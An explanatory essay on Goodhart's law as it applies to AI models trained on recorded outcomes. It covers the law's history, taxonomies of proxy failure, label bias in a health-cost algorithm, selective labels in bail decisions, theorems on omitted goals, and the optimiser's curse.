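# Goodhart's law in AI trained on recorded outcomes, and what it means for long-run goals

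## How AI learns from recorded outcomes, and what Goodhart's law says

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a less useful guide once people base decisions on it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. Writers on education, management, public policy and machine learning have since adopted it. The law matters for artificial intelligence because many AI systems learn from records of past results, such as what each patient cost a hospital, whom the police arrested, or which links people clicked. A model that learns from such a record becomes good at predicting it, and the organisation that owns the model then tries to raise or lower the predicted number. But the record is usually only a proxy for what the organisation wants, such as health or safety.

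### From a record to a decision

One example is a public employment service that offers several programmes, including a subsidised warehouse job and a two-year, full-time course for electricians. Its goal is for jobseekers to have steady, well-paid work over the following decades. Nobody can know on the day a jobseeker registers whether that will happen. But for everyone it dealt with in the past ten years, the service has recorded a yes or no under "in work after six months". The service and its numbers are invented, but decisions of this kind go through the same four steps almost anywhere.

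First, someone chooses an outcome to record. Officials often make this choice long before anyone thinks of AI, and they base it on cost and timing. For example, they might record whether someone has a job after six months, because payroll data are cheap to check and six months fits inside a budget year. A *recorded outcome* is a result that someone has written down.

A model then learns to predict the recorded outcome. Each past case includes a description of the jobseeker (x), the programme that person attended (a) and the recorded outcome (y), which is 1 for "in work" and 0 for "not in work". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions, f(x, a), are as close as possible to the recorded values of y on average. With plenty of data, f(x, a) approaches the share of similar people on that programme who had a job at six months. The procedure doesn't measure wages or outcomes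 over decades, so a model can do its task very well and carry no information about either beyond what the six-month outcome happens to contain.

In the third step, the computer calculates f(x, a) for a new jobseeker for every programme and picks the programme with the highest score. Suppose a 24-year-old former shop assistant gets 0.71 for the warehouse job and 0.12 for the electricians' course. The course scores badly because nearly everyone who takes it is still in a classroom at month six. The computer picks the warehouse job, regardless of how either programme would affect this person's earnings at forty.

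Finally, six months later, the service adds another "yes" for the warehouse to the column, then retrains its model on the longer list. No entry shows how the same person would have fared after taking the course, and as fewer people take it, the service collects less and less new evidence about it. This feedback can be even stronger when an algorithm changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulate a recommender system whose suggestions shift its user's tastes, and they conclude that tests on a fixed dataset miss what such a system does after its release.

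The more of these steps a machine carries out, the more strongly the process optimises for the recorded outcome. If the tool only predicts, a caseworker sees "0.12" and does what she thinks best. The score may mislead her, but nothing is searching for high scores yet, and she may know that electricians do well. A tool that recommends also compares the programmes and lists the highest-scoring one first, so each extra programme gives it another chance to find a high score.

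In reinforcement learning, the search for high-scoring outputs happens during training. The model produces an output, such as a training plan or an answer to a question, and receives a score. The training procedure then changes the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely, often over a very large number of rounds. The score may come from events in the world or from a *reward model*, a second model that has learned to predict human ratings. The search covers whatever the model is able to produce, including things that the designers of the score never thought of.

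### Where the law came from

Economists encountered the difference between predicting well and choosing well in the 1970s. Britain had adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) described the experience of running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Other countries had similar trouble. Central banks wanted to control inflation and needed an intermediate target that was easier to manage. Each tended to pick the monetary aggregate (a total of certain kinds of money, such as cash and bank deposits) that had so far kept the steadiest relation to national income.

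By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. The oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74 explain part of this. But in *Goodhart's law* (2018), his own account of the episode, Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns looked most extreme for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he offered his law, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it to control something. He meant it as a joke, and says that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. A few countries in a few turbulent years are weak evidence for a law, and its later reputation owes more to the cases that other people recognised as examples of it.

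Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, independently reached a related conclusion. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that he arguably did so before Goodhart. According to Campbell's law, the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure people come under to corrupt the number, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, managers at an employment office rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs, so the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the jobseekers who most needed help.

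The third ancestor is the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), examined the large statistical models with which economists compared policies. In simplified notation they have the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x stands for policy and other outside influences, ε for random shocks, and θ for a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To compare two policies, they fed two different paths of x into the model and kept θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ summarises how households and firms make decisions, and that they decide partly by what they expect policy to be. Adopt a new policy rule, λ, and θ moves with it, so that economists ought to write θ(λ).

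Lucas applied his argument to the Phillips curve, the past tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation was high. In the model he used, producers raise output when prices rise more than they expected. If a government holds inflation permanently higher, producers come to expect it and output returns to its old path. Lucas praised the models he criticized as short-term forecasters. He denied only that their forecasting record gave any evidence about what a new policy would do. Similarly, the employment service's model may predict six-month employment very accurately under the old way of assigning people, but that accuracy does not establish what will happen when the service uses the model to assign them.

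Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her article on the audit of British universities, and is broader than Goodhart's, which concerns the use of a regularity between two things for control, while hers covers every measure. The essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, on management and metrics, argues that the popular wording "can't be right". Goodhart advised on New Zealand's 1989 central bank law, which introduced modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have opposed targets in general. And if a vaccination campaign aims to reduce smallpox cases, the number of cases is still a good measure of smallpox.

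That seems right for anything people want for its own sake. But one reader of the essay replied that health officials can only count the cases that somebody detects and reports, so they could lower the count by testing less. On this view, very few targets are the very thing people want.

The older claims also differ in what causes the problem. According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), Campbell was looking at people who exploit a metric, and Goodhart at inferences that fail when the rules change. Lucas's claim requires no cheating, only people who adjust sensibly to new circumstances. Goodhart's remark doesn't specify a mechanism, but his later account adds one that the others leave out. Authorities that have set a target want to report success, so they may change their own conduct or ignore it when the people they regulate manipulate the figures.

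AI researchers use the name more broadly than any of these authors did. For Manheim and Garrabrant, a Goodhart effect occurs whenever optimisation breaks the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy, whether or not anybody reacts to the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang even include overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Goodhart's own work on machine learning stays closer to the original sense. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies what happens when people manipulate the facts about themselves that a trained model will use.

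### Goal, metric and discrepancy

So broad a usage needs exact terms, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang supply a compact set. Every option has a value on the *goal*, G, which is what the people using a system want in the end, whether or not anyone can measure it. It also has a value on the *metric* or *proxy*, M, the measured quantity that they optimise in place of the goal. The *discrepancy*, ξ (the Greek letter xi), is the difference between the two:

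M = G + ξ

Suppose both of the shop assistant's options are scored from 0 to 100. The warehouse job has M = 71. If its true worth over a working life is 40, then ξ = +31. The electricians' course has M = 12, and if its true worth is 75, then ξ = −63. The service has access only to the M scores, not the true worth of either option.

ξ covers much more than clerical error. The six-month column could be free of mistakes and ξ would still be large, because the column leaves out wages, the length of the job and everything after month six. The model's own prediction errors go into ξ as well.

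A metric can contain a fair amount of discrepancy and still look trustworthy. When ξ varies independently of G, the correlation between metric and goal across all the options is

ρ = 1 / √(1 + ε²), where ε² = Var(ξ) / Var(G)

If the discrepancy has a quarter of the variance of the goal, ρ is about 0.89, and most organisations would be happy with a proxy that good. But that correlation is across all options, and an organisation that optimises chooses from those that score highest on the metric. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a process searches for or selects high values of the metric. El-Mhamdi and Hoang represent it by α, the share of options that survive the selection. Picking the best of 10 means α = 10%, and picking the best of 10 million means α = 0.00001%. As α shrinks, the correlation among the surviving options can fall towards zero or turn negative, depending on how often the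 discrepancy ξ is very large.

Assuming independence is convenient, but doubtful in the employment example. The electricians' course scores low at six months because it takes two years, which is also why it may lead to better outcomes later. The six-month score therefore systematically underrates one kind of good option, and collecting more six-month records would not correct this.

### Four variants, and the quarrel over them

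A metric can diverge from its goal in several ways. The best-known attempt to classify them is Scott Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which he and David Manheim expanded into a joint paper the next year. Garrabrant describes four variants and illustrates each with basketball, where tall people tend to play better.

- *Regressional Goodhart*: selecting for a high metric also selects for error in it, so a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who in Garrabrant's example is only 6′3″.
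- *Extremal Goodhart*: optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which metric and goal went together, such as Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, who needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal Goodhart*: acting on the metric fails to move the goal, because the link between them was not the cause it seemed or because the action broke it, as when someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball.
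- *Adversarial Goodhart*: another agent with different aims changes its behaviour in response to the metric and breaks the link with the goal, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height.

An online reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, disputes two of the four types. It argues that in regressional Goodhart, the relationship between the measure and the goal doesn't collapse. If taller players are better on average at every height, height is about as useful a guide among the very tall as among everyone else. A scout who picks the tallest candidate misses the best one because height was always an imperfect guide, which the reply considers obvious and not part of the original law. The reply acknowledges that the correlation coefficient usually falls within a narrow range of heights.

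The objection is right about the history. Manheim and Garrabrant say in a footnote that their categories do not match what the older authors discussed, and Garrabrant names the adversarial variant as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original remark. The regressional label is still useful in practice. Garrabrant advises that if selection for error is the only problem, the option with the top score remains the best bet, but the user should expect its true value to be lower than its score. That advice holds as long as very large errors are rare. In the other three variants, the option with the top score may be the wrong choice.

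The reply also criticizes "adversarial" as too broad. The term covers scoring rules that give the wrong outcome the highest score, rules that give the right outcome the highest score but reward bad steps on the way there, and falsification, as when executives at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, inflated earnings statements because their bonuses depended on them. Manheim, answering the post, agreed that this category was less clear than the rest. The 2018 paper had already divided it in two. In one half, agents who know which metric the regulator will use pursue their own aims. In the other, which the paper calls cobra effects, the regulator's own incentive creates the problem. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and that people bred the snakes to collect it.

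In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz classifies the failures differently, tracing all of them to mistaken beliefs about what affects what, how, and where chance comes in. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that causal Goodhart requires no misunderstanding. For example, someone may have an accurate model of the wind at a site and then put up so many windmills that the wind changes. Mateusz would class that as a failure to foresee the effects of one's own action, so the disagreement is partly about words. It still has some bearing on remedies. Better knowledge should fix the failures if they are all mistakes, but if some come from other agents who keep adapting, each improvement in the metric may last only until those agents have learned it.

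Failures of these kinds may defeat the claim that AI trained on recorded outcomes will solve societal problems such as unemployment, crime and ill health. They would do so if real systems optimise the metric so hard that it diverges from the goal and people end up worse off than under the human decisions these systems replace. The claim would still stand if the people in charge can detect the divergence in time to change the metric or stop optimising it.

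## What the record leaves out

A metric can differ from its goal before anyone optimises it. The employment service can introduce a discrepancy in three ways when it records outcomes. It may record the wrong thing, such as whether someone has a job at month six when the goal is a lasting career. It may record the right thing but make more mistakes about some people than others, for instance by checking payroll data, which leave out anyone who became self-employed. And it can only record what happened after the programme each person attended, not what would have happened after a different one.

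These faults look alike in a spreadsheet, but they need different remedies. Perfect records would include the self-employed but wouldn't fix the other two problems. Machine-learning researchers call the recorded outcome a model learns to predict the *label*, and the decision about which outcome to use *label choice*.

### Predicting cost instead of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Outsiders rarely see how such software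 works, but this team had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later bills and health records.

The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically referred patients who scored above the 97th percentile to the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

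The scores predicted spending accurately for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The scores reflected illness much less accurately. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

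The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other explanations, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, mistrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. The software had correctly learned that less money is spent on Black patients' care, and the hospital treated low spending as low need. The bills were accurate, and an auditor who compared the software's predictions with actual spending would have approved it.

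To find out how much depended on the label, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
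| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models find sick and expensive patients, and a hospital could defend using any of them. Yet switching from the first label to the last nearly doubles the share of Black patients among the highest-ranked patients. People often quote a larger change from the same study, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but that comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The simulation measures the size of the disparity, and none of the relabelled models reached 46.5%.

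Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have made it 26.9%. This is some evidence that a professional who sees the score cannot be relied on to notice what it leaves out.

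The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data, covering 3.7 million patients, and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The company and the researchers then switched to a label that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training process, and the excess fell 84% to 7,758.

### Errors that depend on who the person is

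A count of chronic conditions includes only those that a doctor has found. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a paper on data bias and the EU's AI Act, points out that substandard care leads to underdiagnosis in medical data. If Black patients see specialists less often, their true figure may be higher than the recorded 4.8 conditions. A hospital that switches from costs to diagnoses has chosen a better measure, but it may still miss more conditions in one group than in another.

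The same fault is harder to avoid in criminal justice. A court that uses a risk score wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that designers predict rearrest because there are no data on reoffending, and may have no alternative. But police make more arrests where they patrol more, often in poorer neighbourhoods.

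Suppose that 20% of released defendants in each of two equally sized neighbourhoods commit another offence. Police arrest half of these people in the north, which has many patrols, and a quarter in the south, so the rearrest rates are 10% and 5%. A model trained on rearrests without addresses predicts about 7.5% for everyone, which is too low but correctly gives both neighbourhoods the same risk. If the designers add addresses, the model predicts 10% in the north and 5% in the south. These predictions match arrests more closely but are a worse guide to crime, because the actual risk is the same in both neighbourhoods.

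This example goes against the common advice to give a model all the available data because useless information does no harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) argues that this advice often fails when the label is a proxy. It recommends leaving out an input if its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs once the other inputs are taken into account. To apply this rule, designers need some information about the true outcome, which they lack.

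They may therefore have to choose between a label they can predict accurately and one that is a more reliable basis for the decision, as *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* puts it. The article analyses data from COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used, and finds higher risk scores and higher error rates for Black people. Rearrest data alone can't show how much of such a difference comes from offending and how much from policing. A larger dataset wouldn't help, because ten million records from the same police force would only produce more precise estimates of 10% and 5%.

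### Outcomes that past decisions hid

Judges who set bail decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court can learn whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them. Past decisions therefore determine whose outcomes the record contains, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem. Lenders have the same problem, since they see repayments only from people they lent to. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), tests of credit models on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair the models are for all applicants.

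The gaps do more damage than they would if judges released people at random, because judges act on things that are not in the file. Suppose a judge sees 100 young defendants and releases the 40 who came to court with a relative. Four of those 40 miss a hearing, and 24 of the 60 in jail would have missed one if released. The true rate is 28%, but the data contain outcomes only for the released group, whose rate is 10%. A model without information about relatives would treat all 100 as low-risk.

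*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used data from New York City to find a partial way around the problem of missing outcomes. Cases there reach judges more or less at random, and some judges are much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100. The researchers know what happened to all 90. They let the algorithm pick the ten riskiest to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. The two judges' caseloads are similar, and the comparison doesn't require guessing any missing outcomes.

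This comparison can only test an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judge did. To simulate a policy that re-ranks all defendants, the team also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, based on similar defendants whom judges did release. They then checked how much hidden differences between the two groups could change the result.

In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. No court tried either policy. "Crime" in these figures mostly means failure to appear in court, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

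An algorithm can seem to beat a judge because researchers score it on one goal while the judge was balancing several. Kleinberg and colleagues call this mistake omitted-payoff bias. They checked two examples of other concerns judges might have, violent crime and racial inequity. In their simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve its gains while also reducing racial disparities.

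This result is good evidence that raising one metric doesn't always damage everything else people value. But researchers can only check goals they have data on. If a judge released some defendants so they could keep a job or look after their children, an algorithm that jailed those people instead might look like an improvement.

### When omitted goals compete for the same resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when omitting a goal must set it back. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L). People's utility U(s), which represents the goal G, rises when any attribute rises and the rest stay the same. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a floor, its lowest possible value.

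The metric rises with every attribute it covers, but it covers only J of the L attributes. A machine then changes the world little by little until the metric is as high as it can go. The first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above that value, the machine could reduce it slightly without lowering the metric and spend the freed resources on an attribute the metric covers. That would raise the metric, so it could not already have been at its maximum.

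Suppose that the employment service provides quick placements (x) and training (y) and values them equally, so that G = x + y, but it measures only placements, so M = x. Neither can fall below zero, and they share a budget:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of either requires twice as many resources as the one before. The formula comes from *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth (forthcoming), where the two goods are happiness and beauty. Suppose the service starts with three units of each, which uses 16 of the 20.

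| Step | Placements (M) | Training | True worth (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spend the unused budget on placements | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Cut training by one unit | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Cut training further | 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| End all training | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Placements go up at every step. The true worth rises at first because the service has money to spare, then falls as the service cuts training to fund more placements. It gives up two units of training to gain the last quarter of a unit of placements. With the same budget, the service could have had 3.32 units of each and a true worth of 6.64.

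The discrepancy, M − G, starts at −3 and ends at zero, so the metric matches the goal exactly in the last row, where the goal is at its lowest. The harm came from the service's ability to raise its metric by changing the discrepancy, not from the size of the discrepancy itself.

The example also suggests why the bail simulation went so well. If judges were ranking defendants poorly, there was room for a better ranking to improve several things at once, as there is in the first step of the table. Those improvements might not continue under harder optimisation.

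In the table, the damage stops when training reaches zero. A second theorem describes how much worse it can get when floors are lower. The theorem assumes that, for every level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least u is closed and bounded (*compact*). Then, for any u, optimising any incomplete metric eventually pushes utility below u, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Roughly, compactness means that if the world changes too much in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness the guarantee fails.

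The budget example meets this condition. If training could fall to −10, perhaps because the service was leading colleges to close their own courses, the process would end with 4.32 units of placements and a true worth of −5.68. The service would have given up ten more units of training for an extra 0.07 units of placements.

The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers measure only the first two. Total utility rises for a while and then drops below where it started, and the same happens with any other pair.

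### Is a metric a part of what people value?

Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because it can hold even when crude optimisation leaves the service slightly better off. For example, if the service begins with only two units of each good, the true worth rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness is also too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. One could rescale x + y to run from 0 to 1 and keep every state in the same order. Optimising placements would still lead to the same poor outcome, but compactness would no longer hold.

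Neth instead proposes a condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. The service meets this condition when it starts with three units of each, because the best it can do without training is 4.25, which is less than today's 6. It doesn't when it starts with two. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best possible state has some omitted feature above its floor. In that case, maximising the metric can't lead to the best state, but it may still improve on the present one.

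An organisation that already does several things reasonably well therefore has more to lose from a narrow metric than one that does everything badly. The theorems also cover only where the process ends up, not how quickly it gets there. A service that stopped after the first step in the table would have done well.

A more basic difference between metrics is whether they measure any part of what people value. Neth calls a metric that does a subset proxy, and describes two other kinds. One includes all the right features but gives them the wrong weights. The other, a correlated proxy, measures something people don't value but that tends to accompany what they do. Six-month employment is arguably a subset proxy, because having a job at month six is a small part of a good working life. Hospital bills and arrests are not subset proxies. Nobody wants a bigger bill for its own sake, and the hospital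 used bills because sick people tend to have them.

The subset model does not describe the health-cost study very well. Neth shows that the first theorem can still cover correlated proxies, because its proof requires only that the metric rises with whatever it measures. If people value x, a machine maximises y, and both use the same resources, x still falls to its minimum. But this assumes that the machine can move those resources, and the hospital's software only ranked patients for a limited number of places. It did harm by sending help to the wrong people, but it could not take resources away from everyone's health to raise the bills.

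The theorem better describes an organisation that controls a budget and keeps reallocating it to raise one number. Software that ranks people may become part of such an organisation, which would make the theorem more relevant. Neth adds that a lack of control might prevent the worst outcomes, but thinks it unwise to rely on that.

### What a better label can repair

Choosing a better label works best when a better outcome is already on record. The hospital had diagnoses and blood tests as well as bills, so the researchers could change the label without waiting for new patients to fall ill. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases can be fixed, but stress that producing a good label requires a deep understanding of the field. The employment service could add wages to its record, but not earnings at forty, which would be known too late to train this year's model.

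Errors that vary by group are harder to correct. A hospital can test a sample of patients from every group instead of relying on recorded diagnoses, but no equivalent test exists for crime. Victim surveys can help estimate how much crime the police miss in an area, but they can't show which released defendants committed it.

Changing the label does not supply the outcomes that past decisions kept anyone from observing. A court that switches from predicting missed hearings to predicting violent crime still has no data on what the people in jail would have done if released. To get such data, someone has to treat similar people differently, as New York's judges did by accident. A lender could approve a few applicants at random and accept the losses, but few judges would release defendants at random.

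Adding an omitted goal to the metric protects that goal but leaves the other omitted goals exposed, since the theorem holds for any metric that leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the machine could hold every omitted attribute constant, or that people could keep changing the metric to cover whatever matters most at the moment. They prove that combining the two leads to the best possible state, under their model's assumptions. Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, in which case they would hardly need a proxy.

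Neth's own, more modest suggestion is to optimise the best metric available, stop if things seem to be getting worse overall, and then try to construct a better one. People would need to know only whether the goal is going up or down. Even that can be difficult, because changes may take time to appear and may have other causes. People also need evidence that doesn't come from the metric. At the hospital, the bills matched the scores, and researchers found the problem only when they compared the scores with diagnoses and blood tests.

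## Selecting the highest score: error and extreme cases

Suppose the employment service repairs its record by following people for years, recording their wages and including the self-employed. Its metric will still contain some error, because some programmes have few participants and some participants are lucky. The programme with the highest score will therefore tend to be one that had good luck.

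### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose the service compares 100 programmes and scales their true worth, G, to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is M = G + ξ. Assume that ξ has a mean of 0 and is independent of G, and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). We want to find the average true worth of a programme that scores m.

Take the quantity G − kM, where k is some fixed fraction. Its covariance with M is Var(G) − k(Var(G) + Var(ξ)), which is zero when k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)). Here G and M are jointly normal, so zero covariance means that G − kM is independent of M. Its average is therefore zero at every score, and

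E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

The left side is the average worth of programmes that score m. If goal and discrepancy vary equally, that average is half the score.

| Programmes compared | Average top score | Average true worth of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The highest-scoring of 100 programmes has a score of about 3.55 but is worth about 1.77. If the service could see true worth directly, it could find a programme worth 2.51. Without that information, it is still right to pick the highest score, because expected worth rises with the score, but it would be wrong to promise the minister a worth of 3.55.

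Decision analysts call this overestimate the optimiser's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse lies in the optimistic estimate, not in the decision. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, from about 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three to about 2 with thirty, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. These figures assume the options are all equally good. When some are clearly better than others, winning depends less on luck and the disappointment is smaller, as Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) to their simulations confirms.

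Stuart Armstrong's post *All I know is Goodhart* argues for maximising the metric without assuming bell curves. If a designer has no idea which way the metric errs, every possible error is as likely as its opposite, so the errors cancel and the metric is the best guide available. But people who cite Goodhart's law usually believe something more specific, such as Armstrong's example that a factory maximising "straight pieces of metal" will make fewer real nails. Anyone who believes this doesn't think the errors are symmetric, and should do something other than maximise the metric. One reader replied that knowing this helps little, since a slightly different metric might fail just as badly. The designer has to know more about the error to tell when to distrust a high score.

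### When a higher score stops helping

The frequency of very large errors matters most. They are extremely rare if errors follow a normal distribution. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that a normally distributed value at least four standard deviations above average has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above. A very high score therefore usually comes from a fairly good option combined with a fairly lucky error, since either one alone would have to be extraordinary to produce that score.

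Some distributions are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. One common kind follows a power law. For example, if the chance of an error above x is proportional to 1/x³, about half of the errors above 4 are also above 5. A very high score then usually comes from a huge error or a huge true value, and seldom from a moderately large amount of both.

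The largest error also grows much faster with the size of the search under this power law than under a normal distribution. A formula in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) implies that, under the power law, the largest of 100 draws is typically about 5 times the smallest possible value, and the largest of 100,000 is about 52 times. For a normal distribution, the same increase in draws raises the average maximum from 2.5 to 4.4 standard deviations above the mean.

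El-Mhamdi and Hoang use these differences to define two strengths of Goodhart's law. In the *weak* form, the correlation between metric and goal among the surviving options falls to about zero, so further selection doesn't help. In the *strong* form, the correlation becomes negative, so further selection does harm. When goal and discrepancy are both normally distributed, they find only a very weak effect, because the correlation fades extremely slowly. When the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, the average goal rises and then levels off. If the discrepancy instead follows a power law, the average goal rises, then drops sharply to the level expected from a random choice.

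To illustrate the drop, suppose that true worth runs from 0 to 1 and the service keeps only programmes that score above 5. A programme of worth 1 needs an error above 4 to be kept, and one of worth 0 needs an error above 5. Under one of the power laws in the paper, errors above a threshold exceed it by two-thirds of its value on average. The programmes of worth 1 that are kept will therefore average 5 + 2.67 = 7.67, and those of worth 0 will average 5 + 3.33 = 8.33, so among the programmes kept, those with higher scores tend to be worth less.

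El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from this case. They warn against keeping a smaller share of options than

α ≈ √(ρ⁻² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal across all options. A metric with ρ = 0.9 would then allow the service to select roughly the top half, and one with ρ = 0.99 the top 14%. To select the top 1% safely, it would need ρ ≈ 0.99995. Hardly any metric in social policy comes close to that.

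These figures assume a bounded goal and a power-law discrepancy, and they change enormously under other assumptions. The derivation also assumes a correlation very close to 1, so the result for 0.9 is only a rough extrapolation. If goal and discrepancy are both normal, ρ = 0.99 would let the service pick the best of about 50 billion options before the correlation faded much. If both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the metric becomes a better guide as selection gets stricter. If the discrepancy has the heavier tail, stricter selection eventually does harm, but in the example El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, the harm begins only at about one option in four million. The correlation alone is therefore a poor guide to how strictly one can select.

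*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a milder category, called *benign*. In this case, the correlation between score and goal among the selected cases goes to zero, but the average value of the goal keeps rising towards its maximum. The normal distribution is an example. Anyone who watched only the correlation would stop selecting too early.

Their paper also drops the assumption that discrepancy and goal are independent. For normal distributions, the average worth of options that score above a high threshold m becomes approximately

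m · (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2·Cov(G, ξ))

If Var(G) = 1, Var(ξ) = 0.5 and the covariance is zero, raising the threshold by one point raises worth by 0.67 points. A covariance of +0.3 lowers this gain to 0.62, and one of −0.3 raises it to 0.78. So a metric that somewhat underrates good options can still be worth maximising. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Without that condition, a strongly negative covariance can make the numerator negative, and higher scores then mean lower worth from the start. Six-month employment could be such a metric, because the electricians' course scores so low on it.

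When the error has a heavy tail, dependence between the error and the goal can make the results of selection much worse. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and selection drives the average goal down to its minimum. Surprisingly, the average falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold cuts it to a quarter if the tail exponent is 3, and to a sixteenth if the exponent is 5, which means a lighter tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case in which hard enough selection makes the goal infinitely bad, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so an audit of only averages and variances would miss the problem.

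### Beyond the range of the data

In the cases so far, the relation between metric and goal has been the same for all options, and selection only changed which options were kept. In extremal Goodhart, the optimiser reaches options where that relation is different. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen.

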